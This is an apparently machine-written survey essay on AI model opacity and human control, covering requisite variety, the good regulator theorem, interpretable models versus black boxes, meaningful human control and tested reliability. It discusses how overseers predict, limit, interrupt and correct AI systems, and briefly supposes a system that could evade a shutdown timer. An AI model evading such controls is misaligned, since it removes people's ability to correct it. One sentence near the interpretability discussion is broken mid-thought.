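# Model opacity and human control of AI systems across applications

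## What opacity and control mean

Model opacity is the degree to which a given person cannot find out how an AI system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Systems that read medical scans, score loan applications or write software are often opaque, sometimes even to the people who built them. Human control over such a system means that people can predict what it does, limit it, interrupt it, correct it and answer for the results. Lawmakers, standards bodies and users ask for this control, but researchers disagree about whether it is possible while the system remains opaque. Some hold that control requires understanding the system's internal reasoning. Others would accept a long record of good test results, or safeguards around the system that engineers do understand. Many people think the answer depends on how much harm an error could do.

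Some of the disagreement comes from the words "opacity" and "control". A system can be opaque to a guard but fairly clear to an engineer, and a person may be able to stop a machine without knowing what it will do next.

### Why a trained network is opaque

A program might refuse a loan when the monthly repayment exceeds a third of the applicant's income. The programmer who wrote that rule can explain why she wrote it, and anyone who reads the programming language can find it in the code.

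A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the right answer for many examples, each time adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the examples, the layout of the layers and the measure of error, but they don't choose the weights or write down what each one is for.

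A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels supplies 10,000 inputs, and connecting each of them to a first layer of 1,000 units takes ten million weights. The developer can print all the weights and redo the multiplications by hand, which would take about three years of nonstop work at ten seconds each. She would get the same output as the machine but still could not explain why it came out that way. The philosopher Greif points to this puzzle in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. An algorithm is by definition a finite series of unambiguous steps, so one might expect computer models to be paradigms of transparency.

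The contrast with ordinary code is not absolute. People cannot follow very large conventional programs either, and some trained models are small enough to follow. Wood and Rebera (2026) exclude these small models from their argument in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* because people can understand them.

### Where opacity comes from, and for whom

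In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, a classification that much of the later literature uses. The first is secrecy, when a company or state withholds how a system works. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code, let alone a table of weights. The third is the scale and form of machine learning, which fits a model to data whether or not a person can follow the result.

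Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A court order or a compulsory audit can end secrecy, and an agency can hire people who have the expertise. Neither helps with the third source, because a regulator who obtains the whole model and its training data still has roughly the same difficulty understanding its ten million weights as the company's own engineers do. A law that only forces disclosure can therefore achieve full disclosure without reducing the deepest kind of opacity.

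How deep opacity goes is unsettled. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it if not for a practical obstacle, such as the number of connections, or a developer who retrains the model every few weeks, so that each review is out of date when it appears. It is opaque in principle when nobody, including the developer, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera give several reasons for this second condition, including mathematics that nobody has worked out yet, layers whose meaning people cannot identify, and programs that rewrite themselves while running. The first and third may be only practical obstacles, since somebody may work out the mathematics later and a good log might deal with the program that rewrites itself. Wood and Rebera consider virtually all systems trained on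 large datasets opaque in both senses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the computations inside neural networks, are betting that such systems are not opaque in principle.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), whom Greif quotes, gives a stricter definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. Read literally, the first condition makes nearly everything opaque to nearly everyone, since few drivers, for example, know all the relevant elements of a gearbox. Whether a process counts as opaque therefore depends on which elements are relevant, and that depends on who is asking.

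Transparency, in the sense of making information available to a particular audience, can help one person and be useless to another. Suppose a camera system that flags people carrying weapons mistakes a man's umbrella for a rifle. The developer knows how she trained the system and how it scored in tests, but can't explain this mistake. The guard who operates it sees the alarm and the picture, and after some months may notice that the system makes mistakes at dusk. A regulator has whatever documents it can legally obtain. The man may not even know that a machine flagged him. These people also need different things. The developer wants to fix the fault, the guard wants to know whether to believe the alarm, the regulator cares about error rates, and the man wants a reason he can contest.

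People who call for opening the black box tend to miss a further distinction, which Greif takes from Florian Boge, between ignorance of how a model operates and ignorance of what it represents. The two often occur together, but someone could establish that the camera system responds to long, dark, straight shapes near a hand without tracing any of its weights. One could also trace many of the weights without learning which feature of the world they represent. Knowing which shapes the system responds to is far more useful to the guard than knowing how its weights work.

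### What control consists of

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing about losing control of AI never establishes what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goal must not be a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it will happen anyway. They call whoever sets the goal the entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach it the system. If a manager wants to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C, she is the entity, and the thermostat and heating are her system.

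She needs four things to be in control. She must be able to set goals and change them when they fail. Her system must sense, decide and intervene in a loop, because the weather keeps changing. It must also have enough capacity to deal with the weather. A weak boiler fails in a blizzard, and so does a strong one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole, which is trivial for a boiler and hard for anything with goals of its own. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company, whose drivers must want to reach the right address but can have unrelated goals, such as learning the guitar. The last two conditions also conflict, because the freedom that lets a driver find a way round a closed road also lets him act against the company's interests.

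On this account, control is never total and exists at different levels. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls the herd without controlling each sheep. Chin and colleagues go further, describing how people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. This notion of control is broader than the one in most laws and standards, which usually require control over the machine itself. The four conditions still apply well enough, but the third needs a closer look.

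It goes back to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presented it as a game between a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. An online retelling of the chapter, *Ashby Ch 11*, has the grid in this form:

| | R picks α | R picks β | R picks γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D picks row 1** | b | a | c |
| **D picks row 2** | a | c | b |
| **D picks row 3** | c | b | a |

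D picks a row. R sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. Suppose R wants *a*. R answers row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ, and wins every time. Now take γ away. Row 3 yields only *c* or *b*, so R can hold the outcomes down to two letters but never to one. With a single column left, all three letters turn up. On a grid like this one, where no letter repeats within a column, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of replies. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, and *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the rule as

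V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety left in the outcomes that matter, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and K is what buffering absorbs without a response, as thick walls do for the thermostat. Control means a small V(E), which requires more varied responses, less varied disturbances or more buffering.

R's success also depends on what R knows. R moves second; forced to choose blind, R gets all three letters whichever column it is. R needs the grid as well. But R does not need to know *why* row 1 and β give *a*. A list of which reply produces which letter is enough, and such a list is behavioural knowledge: knowledge of what a system does under which conditions, gained from outside. Mechanistic knowledge, of the internal computation that produces the behaviour, would be an account of how the grid came to have those letters.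 (Ashby later argued with Roger Conant that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, which may or may not demand more than the grid.)

Nobody has the full grid for a neural network. Even if each of those 10,000 pixels could only be black or white, the number of possible pictures would have more than 3,000 digits. Testers fill in some rows and infer the rest, and much of the dispute over opaque systems is about how far people can trust the inferred rows.

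Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called Ashby's law a limited tautology and warned that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss ways to build effective controllers. The game gives him some support. The count holds because each reply in the grid has a different effect against each disturbance, whereas a fuse has one response, cutting the current, that covers many faults nobody has listed. An off switch works the same way wherever "off" is a safe condition, as it is for a heater but not for an aircraft in flight.

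Chin and colleagues distinguish between intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, and effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. A boiler configured never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety. The distinction matters for human overseers because the same is true of a supervisor who has a stop button but never presses it.

### Five requirements

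Engineers define control more narrowly. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines controlling something as monitoring its output, comparing that with the expected output, and taking corrective action when the two differ. Together with the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, this definition covers most of what control requires.

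People need an expected output to compare against, so they must be able to *predict* the system, at least roughly. They must be able to *limit* it by restricting where, when and on what it acts. This reduces the disturbances they have to respond to, which in Ashby's terms is as good as having more responses. They must be able to *interrupt* it, for which the specification defines three terms. A control point is a part of the interface where somebody can apply control. A transfer of control is the handover of control points from one controller to another. A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe, which is a strict rule for an opaque machine. People must also be able to *correct* the system, both by undoing a wrong output and by preventing the same error from recurring.

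The fifth requirement, that somebody answer for the results, comes from law and ethics rather than engineering. In the ISO/IEC definition, the controller may be an authorised human or another external agent, so one machine could satisfy it by supervising another. Wood and Rebera argue that a machine can take over the functional part of a human role, but the responsibility always passes to other people.

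The table lists the least knowledge each requirement seems to need. "Reasons for a single case" means an explanation of why the system gave a particular output for a particular input.

| Requirement | Least knowledge it seems to need | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Behavioural: error rates under the conditions of use | **Yes.** For inputs unlike the tested ones, some hold that only mechanistic knowledge will do |
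| Limit | Behavioural: which errors occur, where, and how bad they are | **Yes.** Perhaps also some grasp of how the system functions |
| Interrupt | Behavioural: a visible sign of trouble, and a safe state to go to | Hardly, if the trouble shows from outside and in time |
| Correct | For one output, reasons for the single case or an independent check; for repeated errors, behavioural | **Yes.** A repair that passes the tests may have left the cause in place |
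| Answer for | Reasons for the single case | **Yes.** Some would accept good grounds for having used the system at all |

The entry for limits needs a defence because Wood and Rebera write that setting limits takes a minimal understanding of how the system functions, and that anyone without it ought not to deploy the system. But they go on to list the mistakes the system might make and how severe those would be, and a thorough test would reveal most of this. They also compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who reads an animal's state from small cues without knowing its neurology. This is also knowledge of behaviour, though it is hard to write down or pass on to a regulator.

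Mechanistic knowledge appears only in the column of disputes. This may make the case for doing without it look stronger than it is, because the minimums assume that a system behaves in use as it did under test, and people who think mechanistic knowledge is necessary dispute that assumption.

### One detector, two jobs

Wood and Rebera describe a case that shows the requirements can be met separately. Security services use an opaque detector to flag possible threats. It flags an unarmed person because of a quirk in its training that its users could not have foreseen. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same detector were built into an autonomous weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, the same error would make the weapon fire at the unarmed person.

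The detector is equally opaque in both jobs, so opacity alone cannot explain the difference. The guard could not predict this error in either job, but in the first she did not need to.

The operator most clearly loses the ability to interrupt the weapon. In Wood and Rebera's version, it may be out of range of the operator's connection, so nobody can halt a mistaken engagement once it has begun. A perfectly transparent detector would be just as hard to stop, because the obstacle is distance here and speed in other cases.

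Opacity itself makes it harder to set limits on a system. While the guard reviewed every alarm, her review was the limit. Without her, somebody has to set limits in advance, and Wood and Rebera worry that users cannot exclude mistakes they do not know are possible. That is true of fine limits, such as "ignore people with umbrellas", but less true of coarse ones. A commander can confine the weapon to one area for one hour without knowing how it responds to umbrellas, and Wood and Rebera recommend limits of place and time when a system is poorly understood.

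Mistakes are harder to correct with the weapon than with the guard, for two reasons. Nobody can take back a shot, whereas a false alarm takes a minute of the guard's time. The guard's decisions to overrule the system also leave a record of false alarms that a developer could learn from, while the weapon leaves no such record unless somebody investigates afterwards. Accountability changes too. The guard was accountable for a decision about a person she had looked at, but whoever deploys the weapon is accountable for a decision made before that person came into view. Whether that is enough is partly a question for the law of weapons.

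The usual names for these arrangements describe the person's role. A system with a human in the loop cannot complete its task until a person approves, as in the guard's first job. A system with a human on the loop proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. The weapon out of radio range has no human in or on the loop.

Having a person in the loop or on the loop does not guarantee control. The person may understand the system poorly, may be unable to follow every step, may be too slow (no human can intervene in high-frequency trading), or may defer to the machine out of automation bias. Suppose a guard needs fifteen seconds to check a clip from a security camera. If she is in the loop, she can check 240 alarms an hour, so if the cameras raise 400, the other 160 must wait or she must approve them without looking. If she is on the loop, and the system acts unless she objects within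 ten seconds, she can object only before she has finished checking the clip.

Given enough time, the guard in the first job does well without knowing the detector's reasons or weights. The video lets her see for herself what the detector judged, and she is competent to judge it without the detector's help. If she had only the alarm, she would still formally be in the loop, but she could not check the detector's judgment. The overseer of a system that predicts who will be dangerous next month is always in that position, because next month's events cannot yet be observed.

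## The view that control requires understanding

A supervisor who cannot check a system's prediction against the world can rely on the system's track record, or she can find out how it reached the prediction and judge that process. Many writers hold that only the second option gives her control. They draw on a theorem about regulators, a critique of the explanations people attach to opaque models, and a theory of moral responsibility. These lead to rather different conclusions, and they concern the system's internal workings less than one might expect.

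### The good regulator theorem

Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a regulator has. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) turned to what a regulator must know. They observed that people had built models of airports and hormone systems because models seemed to help, and claimed to prove that a regulator must have one. If they are right, controlling an AI system requires a model of it, and nobody has a very good model of a large neural network.

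Suppose a gardener has to keep a greenhouse at the right temperature. The weather is the state of the system, S. Her response is R, and the temperature indoors is the outcome, Z. (In the full setup a disturbance acts on both the system and the regulator, but the proof does without it.) Weather and response together settle the outcome:

| Weather (S) | She heats | She does nothing | She opens the vents |
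|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold** | right | too cold | too cold |
| **Mild** | too hot | right | right |
| **Hot** | too hot | too hot | right |

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and about 1.58 bits when three outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator makes it as small as possible.

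Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally likely. The gardener heats the greenhouse on cold days, opens the vents on hot days, and on mild days tosses a coin to decide between heating and doing nothing. The greenhouse is at the right temperature five days in six on average and too hot the rest of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Entropy always falls when probability moves from a less common outcome to a more common one, so she does better the less often she heats on mild days, and the entropy is zero if she never does. Conant and Ashby's central lemma generalises this to say that a regulator that chooses at random between two outcomes in the same state cannot be optimal, because favouring the more common outcome would lower the entropy.

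An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that produce the same outcome. On mild days, the gardener could toss a coin to decide whether to open the vents, and the temperature would be right either way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex and exclude it. Without the coin toss, each kind of weather has exactly one response, so R = h(S) for some function h. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby count any regulator of this kind as a model of the system.

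That result is much weaker than the title suggests. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online walk-through of the proof, points out that the function may be constant. If opening the vents gave the right temperature in any weather, the gardener's best policy would be to leave them open and never look outside. Her policy would still be a function of the weather, but it is hard to see what it models.

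Low entropy doesn't guarantee success, either. Suppose her thermometer gives the same reading on cold and mild days, so she must respond to both in the same way. The lowest entropy she can then reach is 0.92 bits. She can reach it by doing nothing on those days and opening the vents on hot ones, which keeps the greenhouse at the right temperature two days in three, or by heating every day, which makes it too hot two days in three.

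In a 2021 blog post, John Wentworth made several of these complaints and then repaired the theorem. Applied to the greenhouse, his version is roughly as follows. The gardener sees only evidence about the weather, such as the morning sky. She takes notes in a small notebook before she learns whether she is growing orchids, tomatoes or something else. If the possible crops are varied enough, the shortest notes that still let her respond as well as possible contain exactly the probability of each kind of weather, given what she saw, and so can fairly be called a model. For AI, the condition about crops suggests that the more varied the situations an overseer may face, the more she has to know about the system in advance.

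In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings stay within a set of acceptable states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, so an observer may credit it with the belief that the door is open and will stay open. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one also satisfies the theorem, but her beliefs are real knowledge. Virgo and colleagues treat the model as belonging to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent.

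Control engineering has a strict theorem called the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes it, a controller for a linear system can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly and robustly only if it contains a copy of whatever generates them. For example, a controller that removes a steady 50-hertz hum must itself contain something that oscillates at 50 hertz. For nonlinear systems, which include neural networks, the guarantee holds only under further conditions. Ruffini's own result is looser and broader. It applies when a regulator makes the world's output Δ bits simpler than it would otherwise be. The pairing of that regulator with that world becomes roughly half as plausible for each bit by which the information they share falls short of Δ. A regulator can share this information with the world without containing a copy of the world's workings.

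These results do not require the gardener to understand thermodynamics. She needs to know which weather calls for which response, and sometimes not even that. For AI systems, the theorems support a need for some behavioural knowledge but leave mechanistic knowledge optional. They also show when opacity would be a problem. The gardener can treat mild and hot days alike without harm, but she could not respond correctly if cold and hot days looked the same. An AI system may likewise have internal conditions that call for opposite responses but look identical from outside. Its overseers then need either a test that distinguishes them or a way to inspect the system's internals.

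The 1970 paper also contains an argument about a cow, which arguably makes a better case for understanding than the paper's theorem does.

Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation by error from regulation by cause. A centre in a cow's brain regulates by error, raising heat production only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin allow regulation by cause because they respond earlier. When experimenters drive ice-cold air past the animal, its brain temperature rises without falling first. Regulation by cause can in principle remove all error, which regulation by error never can. A supervisor who watches an AI system for bad outputs is regulating by error, which works poorly when nobody can undo a bad output. However, the cow's skin nerves give it an early sign of trouble, and an overseer could have one too without knowing how the system computes.

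### Explanations that misstate the model

Developers often train an opaque model and then use a second method to produce a post-hoc explanation of its outputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that such explanations must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person reading it cannot tell whether it is right in a given case.

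The inventors of LIME, a popular method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to one output, conceded that a completely faithful explanation would often have to be a complete description of the model. Demichelis (2024) quotes them in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* and thinks full transparency is a vain hope for this reason, comparing it to a map as large as the country.

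Two models can produce the same outputs using different information, so matching a model's outputs may not reveal how it works. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race can help a linear model predict the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin argues only that ProPublica's model could not show how COMPAS works, not that COMPAS is fair.

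Her other example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced an image-recognition network's answer. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

Explanation software can also fail in a simpler way. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that the obvious way of reading LIME's results reversed every explanation, so that a factor that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. The paper's tests now guard against this error by including a model whose behaviour is already known.

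Rudin's remedy is to use an interpretable model from the start, one simple enough for a person to follow. Her rival to COMPAS is short enough to state in full. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three priors.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in under a minute. It searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

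COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of a model that uses three. A longer form also leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

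The comparison is a strong argument against selling courts a secret score, but a weaker one against opaque machine learning, because COMPAS isn't machine learning. Experts designed it, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the company published it. In Burrell's terms, its opacity comes from secrecy, so disclosure would remove it.

Rudin's proposed rule is also conditional. It would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The first rule allows a black box where the interpretable model is worse, although Rudin writes that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed one. How much her argument restricts the use of black boxes therefore depends on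 how often interpretable models perform as well.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding from more than fifteen years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Researchers have since developed better interpretable models. The most important are additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results, so a doctor can read off how much a patient's age contributes to the predicted risk. Some versions also add a surface for each important pair of inputs.

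Interpretable models can perform very well on tabular data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an additive model, the explainable boosting machine, with opaque models on a health survey. The additive model scored 0.8430, and the main opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand that a gap under 0.005 would not matter. The additive model also processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the best opaque model took nineteen minutes of computation on a graphics processor.

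In other cases, interpretable models perform somewhat worse than opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the opaque model reaches an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the opaque model gets 83 of a thousand such pairs wrong and the additive model 100, about a fifth more. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be readable, which beat standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested. It tied with XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, on two datasets and fell slightly behind it on three. The standard interpretable models therefore mostly trailed XGBoost on those datasets too.

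A developer also cannot easily tell in advance which interpretable model to try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, additive models and searches for short formulas did consistently well. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, as in lending or bail, no method was reliably best, and the properties of the data did not predict which would be. Methods that look for the sparsest model also took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that good interpretable models take effort, but thinks the effort is small compared with the harm of a flawed decision.

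She also objects that these contests compare models on fixed data, whereas in practice people use what they learn from a model to improve the data. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Because her team could interpret the results, they could correct the dataset and drop false assumptions. This improved accuracy far more, an advantage that benchmarks like the ones above don't measure.

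A harder problem for Rudin is that the interpretable models that perform well may not be interpretable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that explainable boosting machines, the method that did so well on the heart survey, often learn surfaces for pairs of inputs that are too jagged for a practitioner to understand or check against what she knows. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a simple bump. On six benchmarks, it was roughly as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with free-form surfaces for pairs, though its accuracy depends on how many bumps a person is willing to inspect.

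*No silver bullet*, a reply to Rudin, argues that the explanations people read off by hand can contain any amount of irrelevant material, even when the model is simple. For example, a clerk reading the three rules from the top would tell a 40-year-old man with five priors that he is not a man aged 18 to 20, that he is not aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and that he has more than three priors. Only the last part matters, since the list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three priors. A computer can quickly find minimal explanations like this one for lists and trees. This complicates Rudin's position but doesn't reverse it, because the explanation here is exact.

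The most direct answer to Rudin is to measure how much an explanation loses. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* does this by building a new predictor out of the explanations alone and comparing it with the black box. The loss comes from inputs that depend on one another, and at the correlations typical of tables it amounts to 1% to 2% of the variation that the predictor accounts for. On this evidence a developer can keep the more accurate model and still see most of what it does. I would be cautious

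, a rejected applicant might reply, since a small average loss doesn't tell me whether my own explanation is one of the wrong ones.

*Stop comparing spells* considers the dilemma that arises when an opaque model really is more accurate than an interpretable one. In a hypothetical case, one model predicts cardiac arrest from five familiar measurements and catches 75% of cases, while another combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can follow and catches 85%. Among a thousand patients about to suffer an arrest, the opaque model would catch a hundred more, though a real choice would also depend on how many false alarms each model raised. The paper still defends interpretability, arguing in part that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the opposite view, that doctors must use whatever gives the best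 outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

Simple models are harder to substitute for deep networks in work with images and language. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives the usual view that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tables, while deep networks generally win where data is plentiful. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a statement of principles from Rudin's side, maintains that researchers have made vision networks far more interpretable without losing accuracy. But people can read only some parts of these networks, and nobody can follow their whole computation as one can follow three rules about age and priors. Developers of translation or writing software have no short rule list to switch to. Demichelis argues that no such list could exist, because fixed rules would remove the flexibility that makes these networks useful. Rudin's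 rule therefore hardly restricts the developer of a language model, though it restricts a lender or a court a good deal.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a theory of meaningful human control, which addresses when people remain responsible for what a machine does. The theory grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises its two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and keep doing so as circumstances change. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must be able to understand what it does and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand how others might reasonably judge those effects and her own part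 in them.

This idea of control is demanding, but it doesn't require anyone to operate the machine directly. A legislator or designer can have meaningful control over a machine that runs years later and far away, as long as it still responds to her reasons. Someone operating the machine directly may lack that control if she has no idea what it is likely to do.

Tracking provides the best support for the view that control requires understanding. Demichelis describes an image classifier that confused wolves with snow because the wolves in its training photographs all stood in snow. Suppose a farmer connects such a classifier to a gate that is meant to close when a wolf approaches. The gate may work all winter, but it responds to snow, while the farmer's reason for having it is to keep her sheep safe. Its winter record cannot reveal this difference, and when the snow is gone in spring, the gate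 will stay open even if a wolf approaches.

A photograph of a wolf on grass would have exposed the fault without anyone examining the model's weights, but a tester would have had to think of trying one. A method such as LIME might have pointed to the snow, even if it could not give a faithful account of the whole model. The harder it is to guess what a system might be responding to, the more valuable it is to examine its internal workings. This is one reason Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants researchers to learn to interpret large models.

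The tracing condition is easier to meet. It requires understanding a system's functions and effects, which a person can do without knowing its mechanisms, much as Wood and Rebera's animal handler does. But it still rules out deploying a system whose likely effects nobody involved has the means to understand.

Liu and Xu draw the stronger conclusion that "without transparency, humans cannot control AI". Their evidence is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it discriminated against women. They argue that people could not spot the bias quickly because Amazon had not adequately disclosed the training data and how the tool selected features. The example shows that opacity can delay the discovery of a fault. It hardly shows that control was impossible, since Amazon stopped the tool, and anyone with access could have looked for the bias by submitting matched applications from men and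 women.

Liu and Xu use "transparency" to mean that developers reveal the main principles of the algorithm, users know they are dealing with a machine, and regulators have access to its logs. A company could do all of this for a network that nobody understands. Liu and Xu ask for more when a person must act on a single output. A judge who receives a recommendation for a heavy sentence cannot assess it without knowing whether it rests on the crime, earlier convictions or something else. This is a good argument for giving reasons for individual outputs. However, Liu and Xu accept local explanations of complex models for this purpose, and Rudin thinks nobody should trust such explanations. Experiments are needed to determine whether they help people catch errors.

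### Yampolskiy's stricter conclusion

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than any of these writers, concluding that people should not build systems they can neither explain nor predict. He argues that no explanation of a sufficiently complex system can be both fully accurate and comprehensible to people, which is close to Rudin's point about post-hoc explanations. He also argues that people cannot consistently predict the particular actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. For example, someone who could predict every move of a superior chess program could play as well as the program. Yampolskiy has in mind systems that have no simpler equivalent, so Rudin's proposal to replace opaque models with simpler ones would not apply to them.

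The main objection is that Yampolskiy's impossibility results concern guarantees over all cases, which control rarely needs. Similarly, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Programmers can still prove that particular programs stop, and they can set a time limit for the rest. The chess player in Yampolskiy's argument cannot predict the program's next move, but she can be confident that it will be legal and probably strong, and that the program will stop when she turns off the computer.

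Yampolskiy's conclusion is more persuasive for a system that could evade the timer, or whose first serious failure would be irreversible. Good behaviour in nearly all cases may not be enough for such a system, and people would want something close to a guarantee, which nobody can give. His results do not show how often a program that sorts X-rays or loan applications fails in actual use, but people can find that out by testing.

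## The view that tested reliability is enough

Many people would let a doctor or an engineer use an opaque system once it has done well enough in tests. They see no special problem in relying on something nobody understands, since people have long relied on drugs and on one another in the same way. The philosophical case for this view is good, but it leaves open how much testing is enough, and some uses would need more testing than anyone can do.

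### Drugs, reliable processes and human judges

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the ethicist London (2019) argues against putting explanations ahead of accuracy, using aspirin and lithium as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades and still don't fully know why it works. A full explanation of a medical recommendation would tie it to a causal model of the body and to principles for acting on that model, but medicine often has no such model. Where causal knowledge is thin, London thinks it can matter more that a method's results are accurate and have been checked than that anyone can explain how the method produces them.

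Understanding a mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often precede death and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so they expected these drugs to save lives. They learned otherwise only from a randomised trial, reported in 1989, in which more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

The comparison with drugs is a little too favorable to AI. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a diagnostic model may be used with a new scanner or a different population, and its maker may replace it next month. The heart trial also counted deaths, whereas developers often test a model by counting its correct answers on stored cases. A correct answer helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it properly and acts on it, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors can understand might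 do more good. But these are mostly arguments for better tests, such as trials that count deaths, which would also capture the effects of doctors misreading a model's answers.

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people who call for interpretability seldom make clear what it is, and usually want it as a means to some other goal. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a lender's model treats women unfairly, and can find out by submitting applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, without examining the model's inner workings. Krishnan recommends pursuing such goals directly. This works well for goals that concern many cases at once, but less well for a rejected applicant whose goal is to learn why she was rejected. The regulator also has to suspect unfairness to women before testing for it.

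Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) support the view with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilists think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight, for example, can know that a bus is coming without knowing any optics. Durán and Formanek list four signs that a computer model is reliable: engineers have verified the program and validated it against the world, its results hold under small changes in the assumptions, similar methods have a history of success, and experts judge it sound. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the idea to medical AI.

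Philosophers have long objected to reliabilism on the grounds that any process belongs to many types with different success rates. Suppose a program that classifies skin lesions is right 95% of the time overall, 85% of the time on dark skin and 70% of the time on dark skin in poor light. Reliabilism alone doesn't determine which figure applies to a patient with dark skin whose doctor took the picture in poor light.

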